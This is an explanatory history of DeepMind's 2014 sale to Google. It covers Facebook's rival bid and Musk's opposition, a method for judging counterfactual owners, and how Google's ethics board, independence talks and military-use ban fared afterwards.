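# Facebook's bid and the other possible fates of DeepMind in 2013–2014

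## DeepMind and its backers before the sale

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a price that press reports put between $400 million and $650 million. As part of Google it built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, then AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and later the Gemini language models. Facebook also tried to buy DeepMind, Elon Musk tried to stop the sale and buy the company himself, and the founders could in principle have rejected every offer and looked for more investors.

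DeepMind's sale differed from those of other start-ups with several suitors because its founders thought their work might one day endanger everyone, and they bargained with that in mind. Much of the inside story comes from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of the company. The book relies largely on interviews with the founders, so the evidence on many points is what they remembered a decade later.

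### A laboratory with no product

In 2013 DeepMind had fewer than a hundred employees and no revenue. Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (2026), a review of Mallaby's book, similarly describes AGI as computers that match or surpass people at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such AI existed in 2013. Each program was built for a particular job, so one that recognised faces could not translate text.

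DeepMind wanted to build a general intelligence, but news reports of the sale described more modest work. The trade news site MrWeb called it a firm that built learning algorithms for e-commerce and games. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* said DeepMind's speciality could improve speech recognition, and quoted Hassabis on using machine learning to make "our everyday lives more productive and enjoyable".

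People closer to the field knew DeepMind for a program that taught itself to play Atari video games through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, here the game's score. A neural network took in the pixels of the last few frames and estimated, for each possible joystick move, the points still to come if the player made that move and then played well. The program usually picked the move with the highest estimate and occasionally tried a random one. After each move, it adjusted its estimate for that move towards a better-informed one, the points just scored plus the best estimate for the next screen. In symbols, Q(s, a) moves towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where Q is the estimate, s is the screen, a is the move, r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next screen and the moves available there, and γ is a discount a little below 1 that makes distant points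 count for less.

The program outplayed people at *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Enduro*, and it beat earlier programs at *Seaquest*, *Beamrider* and *Q\*bert*. The scores mattered less than the program's ability to learn each game from scratch without DeepMind rewriting its code, which was a very small example of the generality the founders wanted. DeepMind published the work in December 2013. Google had been interested in the company for at least six months by then, so the paper cannot have prompted that interest, although word of the results may have.

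### Why the founders worried

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because someone misuses them or because they pursue ends their makers did not intend and cannot correct. In 2013 it was a fringe concern among AI researchers, but it had concerned Legg since before DeepMind was founded in 2010. Legg, who had met Hassabis at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, lectured on the dangers of advanced AI in 2009.

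DeepMind's first money came through the same circles. According to millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells Mallaby's account, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a gathering for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. There Legg introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the kind of machine DeepMind meant to build, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel.

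Hassabis was somewhat separate from this group but shared one of its assumptions. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's book, quotes a passage on the "singleton" scenario, in which a single project reaches powerful AI first. Hassabis thought this gave the best chance of a safe outcome, and imagined elite scientists in a secluded research centre working only on creating superintelligence safely. Mallaby likens the idea to the Manhattan Project's secret camp in New Mexico.

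The argument is roughly that safety work takes time, and a laboratory with a close rival would lose its lead if it paused to test, whereas a single team well ahead of the field could pause and stay ahead. This holds only if the team keeps its lead, no serious rival appears, and its funder tolerates delay. An owner affects all three conditions. It supplies the computers and salaries that keep a lab ahead, it decides whether the lab must ship products, and fear of the owner may lead other people to start their own labs. *Book review* says the plan did not survive "contact with the egos that AI attracted".

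### Who owned DeepMind

DeepMind's annual return, a public filing, lists its shareholders at the time of the sale. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* gives the main holdings out of 16,406,358 shares. The table shows them alongside the board seats recorded in *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, the company's entry in the Companies House register of British companies.

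| Holder | Shares | Part of the company | Seat on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund (Peter Thiel) | 4,490,487 | 27% | Luke Nosek, from February 2011 |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 21% | From December 2010 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5% | From December 2011 |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4% | From December 2011 |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3% | None |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | not itemised | about 1%, by Tallinn's account | Tallinn, from December 2011 |
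| Horizons Ventures | not itemised | unknown | Probably Bart Swanson, from June 2013 |

Founders Fund was DeepMind's largest single shareholder, although City A.M. called it a small investor. It held more shares than any one founder, but fewer than the 5,039,683 that the three founders held between them. If each share carried one vote, the fund could have blocked a change to the company's constitution on its own, because British law requires a 75% majority for such a change. In practice, its power seems to have been smaller. Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, but Hassabis persuaded him to invest in a London company. According to *Book review*, Thiel had decided by late 2012 not to invest more because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. The fund kept its shares and its director. Pulse calculated that those shares brought the fund about $164 million, based on a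 price of $600 million.

Horizons Ventures, a Hong Kong firm co-founded by Solina Chau, invests the money of the billionaire Li Ka-shing. It held an unspecified part of the 39% of DeepMind's shares that Pulse did not break down, which also included the holdings of Tallinn and smaller investors. Bart Swanson, an American executive, joined DeepMind's board on 11 June 2013. Bdaily (2016) later described Swanson as an adviser to Horizons, so Swanson probably represented the firm at DeepMind. Swanson also sat on the board of Onavo, which Facebook bought, but there is no sign that this connection played any part in Facebook's approach to DeepMind.

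Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, invested in DeepMind after the first round. Tallinn held only a tiny stake but had a seat on the board. Of the outside directors, Tallinn had the clearest public commitment to safety, having co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk in 2012.

Musk first met Hassabis at a conference in 2012, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from a biography of Musk. Hassabis then visited Musk's rocket factory, where Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if civilisation on Earth collapsed. Hassabis suggested that AI might also cause such a collapse. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, and soon afterwards invested $5 million in DeepMind "as a way to monitor what it was doing".

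Musk's $5 million probably didn't let him monitor DeepMind closely. He had 3% of the shares and no seat on the board, so whatever he learned had to come through his friendship with Hassabis or Nosek. The investment did well financially. If the $5 million paid for the trust's whole holding, each share cost Musk about $9.90 and sold for roughly $36.

A DeepMind spokesperson told the press that the founders "always held a board majority", but the appointment dates at Companies House show that they did not always hold most of the seats. For most of 2011, Hassabis was the only founder among three directors. The founders held three of five seats from the end of that year, and three of six after Swanson joined in June 2013. The spokesperson could still be right if the company's rules gave the founders extra votes, as start-ups' rules sometimes do. If they did not, the investors could have deadlocked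 the board during the months when the offers came in.

Nothing suggests that they tried. *Book review* notes that Facebook offered more money than Google, and the shareholders let the lower offer win. Even Nosek, who joined Musk in opposing the sale to Google, did so by seeking money for a rival deal. Whatever the exact votes were, the founders' preferences seem to have settled the matter. So to work out who could have owned DeepMind, it makes sense to ask first which owners Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman would have accepted.

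### From Page's approach to the announcement

Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, approached Hassabis in June 2013. Page had known of DeepMind for some time. Isaacson writes that Musk described the company to him a few weeks after the conversation at the rocket factory. The two were old friends, and Musk often stayed at Page's house. *Book review* says Musk bragged about his investment, which may have helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind. Musk had invested to keep an eye on the company, and he may therefore have led it to the buyer he least wanted. Page did not share Musk's fears about AI. When they argued about this at Musk's birthday party in 2013, Page asked why it would matter if machines one day surpassed people.

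MrWeb, citing *Forbes*, reported in January 2014 that Google had tried and failed to acquire DeepMind in 2012. The date would fit with Musk's talk with Page, but the claim is second-hand and only one sentence long, and Isaacson's account of that year includes no such bid. If the report is true, DeepMind had already refused Google once, and money is the obvious explanation for what changed in the following year. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, according to *Book review*, but disliked the time that fundraising took from research, and Google could credibly promise the computing power that the work would need.

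| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January–March 2012 | DeepMind issues new shares in several batches (Companies House) |
| 2012 | Musk meets Hassabis, invests about $5 million and tells Page about DeepMind (Isaacson) |
| 2012 | Google tries to buy DeepMind and fails (*Forbes*, as relayed by MrWeb; unconfirmed) |
| Late 2012 | Thiel decides against further investment (*Book review*) |
| 11 June 2013 | Swanson joins the board (Companies House) |
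| June 2013 | Page approaches Hassabis |
| Between then and the sale | Facebook holds talks with DeepMind and offers more than Google |
| 2 December 2013 | DeepMind issues more shares (Companies House) |
| End of 2013 | Musk hears of Google's plan and, with Nosek, looks for money to stop it (Isaacson) |
| 19 December 2013 | DeepMind files a change to the rights attached to its shares (Companies House) |
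| 24 January 2014 | All six directors resign and Google's appointees replace them (Companies House) |
| 26 January 2014 | Google confirms the purchase |

The December filings are hard to interpret from outside the company. The new shares, issued eight weeks before the sale, could reflect new investment or employees exercising stock options. The change in share rights could have been part of a funding round or preparation for a sale. The filings do show that DeepMind was still rearranging its ownership while Musk and Nosek were looking for money.

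On Friday 24 January, two days before the sale became public, the founders Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman left DeepMind's board together with Nosek, Tallinn and Swanson. An attorney based at Google's headquarters, a director with an address at Google's Dublin office and a London solicitor replaced them. Such changes are normal when a large company buys a small one, and Hassabis went on running the laboratory. But from that day the founders had no formal control over DeepMind. Any say they kept over how Google used their work depended on promises they had obtained beforehand, including one to set up an ethics and safety board.

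DeepMind went on to do safety research, launch products and provoke rivals under Google's ownership. Would it have been safer if Facebook or Musk had bought it, or if it had not been sold?

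## How to judge an owner DeepMind never had

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. Such claims are hard to avoid here, because anyone who thinks Google made DeepMind safer, or more dangerous, is comparing the real company with one that somebody else owned. Historians often distrust counterfactuals. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) cites E. H. Carr among the critics, who thought them parlour games.

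Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, describes two ways to test a causal claim when an experiment is impossible. A researcher can imagine the same case without the supposed cause, or look for other real cases that lack it. Statisticians count the degrees of freedom in a comparison as the number of cases, minus the number of possible causes, minus one. DeepMind is one case with one possible cause, its owner, which gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and we can't draw a causal conclusion from a comparison with negative degrees of freedom. Other companies that Google and Facebook bought would add cases, but few of them resembled a laboratory trying to build AGI. The analysis therefore has to start from an imagined case and use the real purchases to check it.

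A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Check that the alternative was live, meaning that the people involved could have brought it about with the money, offers and motives they had at the time.
2. Bring it about by changing as little of real history as possible.
3. Project how the new owner would have behaved, using what people knew in 2013, the owner's treatment of other companies it bought, and its later record in AI.
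4. Compare the result with the baseline, which is DeepMind's actual history under Google.

### Was the alternative live?

How plausible a would-be buyer is as DeepMind's owner depends on whether it made an offer (or was about to), whether it could pay, and whether DeepMind's founders and shareholders would have said yes. The same test applies to independence, with new investors in place of the buyer.

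The historian Niall Ferguson proposed counting only alternatives that people at the time considered and wrote down. Levy agrees that people must have considered them, but thinks requiring a written record is too strict, since people don't write everything down and records get lost. Dropping that requirement is sensible for DeepMind, because much of the bargaining survives only in the participants' memories.

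Ferguson's own work shows how easily an alternative can be affordable but unacceptable to the people who would have had to agree to it. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, examines his suggestion that a stronger Germany might have averted the First World War. The suggestion rests on a 1913 plan to add 300,000 men to the army. Germany could probably have found the money, but the chancellor never seriously considered the plan, and Ferguson himself called the extra spending politically impossible. A rich bidder whom DeepMind's founders would have refused is implausible for much the same reason.

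Levy also argues that it is easier to imagine people choosing an option they missed by accident than one they rejected because they judged that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. DeepMind's founders turned down more money from Facebook than Google paid. A sale to Facebook is therefore easy to imagine as far as the offer and the money are concerned, but something would have had to change the founders' minds.

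### Changing as little as possible

*Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) gives six standards for a good counterfactual, including a "minimal-rewrite" rule to alter as few well-established facts as possible. Levy's model case is the claim that the United States would not have invaded Iraq in 2003 if Al Gore had been president. Changing a few disputed ballots in Florida would have put Gore in office. It is harder to judge whether he would then have stayed out of Iraq.

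The rule is needed because each change may have effects of its own. Fearon, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, calls the requirement cotenability, meaning that the imagined event has to be compatible with the other facts the argument relies on. Lebow gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The claim that Richard Nixon would have bombed the Soviet missiles if he had won the close election of 1960 may fail this test, because he would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. Castro might then have fallen, leaving no communist Cuba in which to put missiles.

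The same problem arises when we suppose that Facebook had bought DeepMind. Facebook might have won because Google never bid, in which case the founders would have had less bargaining power and probably received weaker promises. Or it might have won by offering a stronger oversight board than Google did, in which case DeepMind would have joined Facebook with protections that the real Facebook never granted. Facebook would have been a different owner for safety purposes in each case, so an argument that assumes only that Facebook won can switch between the two unnoticed.

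Fearon expects small causes, such as a particular decision, to meet the requirement more easily than large ones. That suggests making the change late, in the last months of 2013, and keeping the founders, their staff, the Atari work and Google's interest in AI as they were. It also rules out giving people traits they did not have, such as a fear of AI among Facebook's leaders or patience as a manager in Musk.

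Not everyone accepts this as a general rule. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, argues that a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause, and Lebow prefers several small, realistic changes to a single unrealistic one. Both points seem right. But Virmajoki also grants that the rule suits anyone who wants to show that events could easily have gone another way, which is the aim in asking who else might have owned DeepMind.

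The effects of even a small change become hard to follow after a few steps. If a scenario depends on *n* events in sequence, its probability is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the chance of that event given the ones before it. Lebow points out that five steps at 50% each have a combined probability of about 3%. In another scenario, Facebook buys DeepMind, Hassabis stays for a decade, Facebook pushes the research into products early, and rivals speed up in response. Even at a generous 70% for each step, the whole scenario has a 24% chance.

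Claims about a direction ("weaker limits on use than under Google") therefore deserve more trust than detailed stories, and claims about 2015 deserve more than claims about 2025. The real course of events was not inevitable, since the path through AlphaGo and AlphaFold to Gemini was also unlikely when seen from 2013.

### Projecting the owner's conduct

Evidence from 2013 is the cleanest because the sale had not yet happened and could not have influenced it. It includes how each potential owner made money, who controlled the company and what its leaders had said about AI. Little of it shows how any of them would have run a laboratory like DeepMind.

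How an owner treated the other companies it bought shows whether it kept its promises once it had control. Fearon worries that cases added for comparison may differ in some way that matters. A photo-sharing app pays for itself quickly and doesn't need a decade of expensive research, so an owner that left one alone might still have interfered with DeepMind. The most useful comparisons are purchases from about the same time in which the seller also bargained for autonomy.

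The later AI record is the richest of the three and the least reliable, because missing out on DeepMind helped to shape it.

It is also easy to overstate how much the choice of owner mattered. Levy describes Frank Harvey's study of whether Al Gore would have gone to war in Iraq as president, which examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of American intelligence. Harvey concluded that Gore probably would have. Other scholars contest that finding, but the same method can be applied to DeepMind. Any owner would have faced the cost of computing and the temptation of a profitable product, so any large company may have done some of what Google did.

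Such pressures can also return events to their old course. Levy quotes the presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy on the 1965 attack at Pleiku, which many people blame for the American escalation in Vietnam. Bundy compared Pleikus to streetcars, because another would soon come along. Likewise, an owner might have kept its promise to keep DeepMind out of commercial work only until the first serious competitor appeared.

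### Five measures of safety

A comparison of possible owners should look at DeepMind's safety trajectory, meaning how its safety research, limits on use, caution about release and effect on rivals would have developed over the years, because "safer" alone is too vague to compare. Five measures cover most of that trajectory, and an outsider could hope to observe a sign of each.

| Measure | What it covers | Observable sign |
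|---|---|---|
| Binding limits on use | Uses that the owner cannot adopt even if it wants to | The owner gives up a contract or product because of the limit |
| Support for safety research | Money, staff and computing for work on keeping AI under control | The share of research staff who work on safety full time |
| Caution about release | Willingness to hold a system back | The lab delays or withholds a finished system after a bad test result |
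| Who can overrule the lab | Control when the lab and its owner disagree | The outcome of an actual dispute between them |
| Racing effect | How far the lab pushes others to move faster and take less care | Rivals' statements or messages from the time that give the lab as their reason |

We can judge an owner mostly by what it did at some sacrifice to itself, because promises are easy to make. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the company tested the model under its own safety framework and that the model met the thresholds for release. This is evidence that Meta has a rule. Withholding a model that failed the test would be better evidence that the rule constrains what Meta releases.

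An owner with the power to overrule its lab can make things worse by forcing a careful lab to launch early, or better by stopping a reckless one. So it matters what the two sides disagreed about as well as who won.

The measures can also conflict. A very secretive lab would look cautious about release, but its secrecy might frighten outsiders into starting a competitor. Adding the five measures into one score would hide such conflicts, so comparing the owners on each measure separately makes more sense.

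Each alternative is compared with Google over the same years. This makes every alternative look a little better at first than it would have been, because Google's broken promises and hurried launches are on record, while an owner that never had DeepMind had no chance to disappoint it.

### Where the judgement goes wrong

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was always likely. Lebow reports an experiment he ran with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which they asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when every more violent ending became impossible. The two questions are logically the same, but the experts saw noticeably more room for chance when answering the second.

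People asked when DeepMind's sale to Google became inevitable will naturally think of Larry Page's approach in June 2013. But Musk and Luke Nosek were still looking for money at the end of that year, which has to be considered when asking when every other owner became impossible. Hindsight also distorts judgements about the possible owners themselves, since nobody in 2013 was choosing between them on how they would handle chatbots.

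Another mistake is to ignore how DeepMind's rivals would have responded. If Facebook had bought DeepMind, Google would still have had its own deep-learning group, Google Brain, and could have spent the purchase price on hiring. Lebow makes a similar objection to Ferguson's hypothetical larger German army, which would have gained Germany nothing if France and Russia had each replied with half as many extra men. A more careful owner for DeepMind might have made the world little safer if Google had then built a less careful laboratory to catch up.

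Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what Google would do with DeepMind. A sale to another company might have removed that motive or given someone else a similar one.

The witnesses also have their own interests. Hassabis chose Google and has reason to present it as the right choice. Musk lost and went on to back a rival, while Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, has reason to say that losing worked out well. This matters even if none of them is lying. Levy warns of "counterfactuals of convenience", which people build to support a view they already hold, and notes that political leaders defend their decisions by stressing how badly the alternatives would have ended.

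According to Lebow's history of the Cuban missile crisis, former Kennedy officials maintained that Khrushchev would never have sent the missiles if Kennedy had been firmer beforehand. Many scholars agreed, and the idea influenced later American policy. Soviet evidence that emerged decades later suggested instead that Khrushchev sent the missiles in secret because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve. For DeepMind, emails and filings from 2013 therefore deserve more weight than interviews from the 2020s, and statements that damage the speaker deserve more weight than flattering ones.

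### An example: Meta's open weights

The remaining mistake is to infer from a company's later conduct how it would have acted as DeepMind's owner. One example is to conclude that Facebook would have given away DeepMind's work, with no way to recall it if someone misused it, because the company later released its Llama language models with open weights. Facebook, which changed its name to Meta in 2021, releases the models' trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them, but it does not release everything needed to rebuild the models from scratch (Axios, 2026).

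Zuckerberg's own account undercuts that conclusion. In a 2024 interview with two early Facebook employees, now partners at the investment firm South Park Commons, he said he had wanted to buy DeepMind. In a clip of the interview, Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg wanted to buy DeepMind* (2024), he said that because Facebook did not end up with "this closed lab", it attracted academics who laid the foundation for its open-source approach. If so, the failed purchase helped cause Facebook's openness, and we can't assume the company would have been as open had it bought DeepMind.

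Zuckerberg's remark calls for some caution because he made it a decade later, to a friendly audience, and presented a defeat as the start of something good. Facebook announced its new AI laboratory in December 2013, before Google's purchase went through, so the order of events was less clear-cut than he suggested.

He has given other reasons. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, he brought up the restrictions that mobile platforms had imposed on developers. In a 2024 essay that Fortune (2025) quotes, he argued that openness keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports much the same argument from him.

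It helps to sort these reasons by date. Facebook already depended on Apple's and Google's phones in 2013, so it would have had that grievance whoever bought DeepMind. If Facebook had bought DeepMind, the academic recruits might not have come, or might have had less influence beside an established lab in London. Meta has also spent recent years trying to catch up with rivals, which gives it less to lose by giving its models away, but with DeepMind it might have been ahead.

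Meta's policy on open release isn't fixed in reality, either. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that a large enough jump in capabilities might make open release unsafe, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta would not say whether it would open its newest model. Meta's open weights are therefore weak evidence of what Facebook would have done with DeepMind. They make an open DeepMind slightly more likely, but Facebook's business in 2013 and its handling of other acquisitions are better guides.

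## What Google promised in 2014 and what became of it

Google won DeepMind by accepting conditions that most buyers would resist. The laboratory would stay in London and run separately from the rest of Google, Google would keep DeepMind's technology out of military use, and an ethics and safety board with outside members would oversee its work. Only the London base clearly survives, as Google backed away from the other commitments in stages over the next twelve years.

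### The price and the conditions

Google first priced DeepMind as an acquihire, the purchase of a company mainly to get its staff. According to Mallaby, Google counted 30 to 40 scientists worth having and valued each at about $10 million, a total of $300 million to $400 million. DeepMind wanted about double. Reports of the final price disagree. Sifted puts it at $400 million, while *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 magazine investigation, puts it at $600 million. City A.M. reported £400 million, then worth about $660 million, so confusion between pounds and dollars may explain part of the disagreement. A price of $400 million would match the top of Google's own estimate, while $600 million would be roughly what DeepMind asked for.

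Suleyman negotiated the conditions with Don Harrison, who handled acquisitions for Google. DeepMind was in a strong bargaining position for a company with no revenue. Facebook had offered more money, and Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. Suleyman also timed his demand well, making the safeguards a condition of the sale while DeepMind could still walk away.

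Harrison then struggled to persuade Google's own board to accept the conditions. The directors were about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a laboratory with no product. Harrison was asking them to rule out military customers as well, and to let a committee that included outsiders decide what happened to the most valuable thing the laboratory might invent. Companies usually buy other companies in order to make such decisions themselves. The directors may have agreed because the promise about AGI would bind Google only if AGI arrived, and most directors of a large company in 2013 would probably have expected that it never would.

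A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale, and that senior London barristers drafted it. The agreement gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created, and prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board.

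Neither company has published the agreement, and DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about it. Outsiders therefore don't know who chose the board's members, who would decide whether a system counted as AGI, or what would happen to the agreement if Google reorganised the laboratory. Whether the founders had obtained a real veto depends on those details.

### A board that met once

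The ethics and safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, nineteen months after the sale. According to Isaacson, Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, and Musk came away thinking the exercise was worthless. A few months later he helped found OpenAI. The board never met again, according to TIME.

Musk's part in it gave Google and DeepMind an obvious reason not to invite outsiders back. People who know enough about AI to oversee a laboratory, and are rich or famous enough to stand up to Google, are also best placed to start a competitor. This is a problem for outside oversight, but it hardly explains why Google did not replace Musk and hold a second meeting.

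Suleyman continued to describe the board as if it were active. In October 2017, Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported his explanation that it dealt with ethical questions about AGI, a problem he thought was 10 to 30 years away. Hodson's source still believed in 2019 that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal protection. Both could have been right about the contract, because a contractual right to control AGI can last for decades even if the board never meets.

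But a board with authority only over AGI had nothing to decide until AGI existed. DeepMind's disputes with Google concerned hospital software, cloud contracts and language models, and nobody claimed that any of these was AGI. A board that never dealt with such disputes would also have had no experience, and probably no staff, when it faced its first decision about AGI.

DeepMind's health division shows how outside oversight worked when there was a product to oversee. Suleyman launched the division in February 2016 to build Streams, an app to warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened. Because the work needed hospital records, he appointed an Independent Review Panel of nine experts. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. People familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight, and that Suleyman scoffed when Bracken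 asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, replied that its members had something more radical, the freedom to speak in public.

That freedom did not give them a say in what came next. Suleyman had bargained for a powerful board over Google, but he had given his own panel very little power. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind answered that no contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospitals' consent, so Google may have kept to the wording. Still, a founder had assured the public about something he turned out not to control.

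### Project Mario

By then the founders had spent years trying to get a stronger arrangement. From 2015 they negotiated with Google for partial independence, under the code name Project Mario. Google reorganised that year under a new parent company, Alphabet, which would own Google and several smaller businesses. DeepMind could have been one of those businesses, with its own board.

The board they proposed would have had three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If each member had one vote and a simple majority decided, a proposal would have needed five votes, so either side would have needed two of the independents if the other opposed it. Alphabet would have lost the automatic majority that an owner normally has, and much would have depended on who picked the independents.

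This was a better design than the 2013 agreement because such a board could have governed the laboratory from its first day instead of waiting for AGI. The two sides got as far as a term sheet in 2016, a usually non-binding outline of a deal that lawyers then turn into contracts.

Sundar Pichai, who had succeeded Page as Google's chief executive in 2015, resisted. Page had been DeepMind's protector, and Hodson calls him a sympathiser at the highest level. Pichai saw AI as the key to Google's future, as Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) notes, so he had good reason to keep control of his best AI laboratory. Page remained head of Alphabet until December 2019, when Pichai, the founders' main opponent, took that job as well and gained the final say.

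A 2018 plan involved $15 billion over ten years, an average of $1.5 billion a year. For comparison, DeepMind lost £477 million, or about $660 million, in 2019. The founders wanted independence from Google while it was covering their rapidly growing costs. They also considered leaving Google with outside money, but did not.

Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call in April 2021 that the talks were over, which The Wall Street Journal revealed the following month. According to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, The Verge's summary of the Journal's report, the founders had suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind.

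Google gave the job of reviewing DeepMind's work to its Advanced Technology Review Council, which consisted mostly of senior Google executives. The founders had asked for a board on which Alphabet held a third of the seats. Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then, sat on the council, and Fudzilla reports that DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was to join.

The founders had much less leverage in these talks than in 2013. Google already owned the company and supplied its computers, so their only threat was to leave and take people with them. That threat was serious because Google had bought the company for its staff, many of whom, in Hodson's account, felt closer to Hassabis than to Google. But leaving would have cost the founders a lot of money, since part of their payment from the sale depended on their staying for a set period. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had extended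 that period by two years. The staff's loyalty may have kept Google talking for six years, but the founders did not get a signed agreement.

### What Google did deliver

Google was far more generous with money than with control. According to Hodson, DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017 and lost £282 million, even after charging other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. The loss grew by more than two-thirds over the next two years. Alphabet could easily afford this, but it didn't support all its loss-making projects so generously. It put Google Fiber, its attempt to become an internet provider, on hold once it was clear that a return would take decades.

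Google funded DeepMind and gave it a good deal of freedom. Sifted describes a laboratory that operated largely independently for years, used Google's hardware, and could pursue speculative research in robotics, protein folding, safety and other fields. AlphaFold came out of this period. Google pushed for commercial uses, and DeepMind worked on cooling Google's data centres and extending the battery life of Android phones, but these were side projects. In 2019 Hodson wrote that Google had still not interfered much, apart from in the health division.

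Google's willingness to fund DeepMind through its losses is the best thing about the baseline, and would be hard for another owner to match. It largely freed Hassabis from the fundraising he had disliked. An owner that honoured every ethics clause but ran out of patience with the losses in 2017 would have left DeepMind weaker, with less money for safety research and other work.

The freedom lasted about nine years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google declared a "code red" out of fear for its search business. In April 2023 it combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as a move to keep from falling behind. Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory had since focused more tightly on improving and selling Gemini, and some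 researchers thought this was displacing the open-ended science that had attracted academics.

Google tolerated expensive, unhurried research for as long as nobody threatened its main business. Later it needed, or believed it needed, its best researchers to help it compete with OpenAI. There is no sign that it decided DeepMind's independence was wrong in principle.

### How the military ban disappeared

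The ban on military use went in stages, and at each stage Google could present the new rule as a reasonable one.

| Date | Rule or event | What it meant for military use |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Google's promise to DeepMind | No military use of DeepMind's technology |
| 2018 | Google's AI Principles | No weapons meant to injure people, but sales to armed forces allowed |
| 2021 | Project Nimbus | Google and Amazon agree to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government |
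| 2023 | Merger with Google Brain | DeepMind's work becomes harder to separate from Google's |
| February 2025 | Revised AI Principles | No named ban on weapons |
| April 2026 | Pentagon contract | Gemini available on classified networks for any lawful government purpose |

The exact wording of the 2014 promise is not public. In 2024 TIME said it covered military and surveillance uses. A later profile in TIME called it a contractual clause against military applications, which disappeared over several corporate restructurings. If that is right, Google may never have formally broken the contract. A clause about DeepMind's technology is much harder to apply to Gemini, which DeepMind and Google Brain built together, than to a separate laboratory in London.

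Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a defence contract. Pichai listed uses that the company would not pursue, including, according to Data Center Dynamics, weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated international norms. The principles covered all of Google, unlike the promise to DeepMind. But they allowed Google to sell products other than weapons to armed forces, and because they were company policy, Google could rewrite them without asking DeepMind's founders or anyone else.

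Google's cloud business later sold AI that included DeepMind's work to military customers. One DeepMind employee said of military work that "this isn't really our decision any more". In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking its leaders to cut off military users and set up a new body to keep them out. TIME found three months later that Google had done neither. Ibrahim had told staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service bound its cloud customers. Several Google workers doubted that the company could see enough of what government customers did to enforce those terms.

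Google dropped its ban on weapons next. On 4 February 2025, in Google's *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced new principles that no longer listed forbidden uses. Google would instead respect international law and human rights, and assess whether each project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". Hassabis and Manyika pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Soon afterwards Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that "our values and our intent has not changed".

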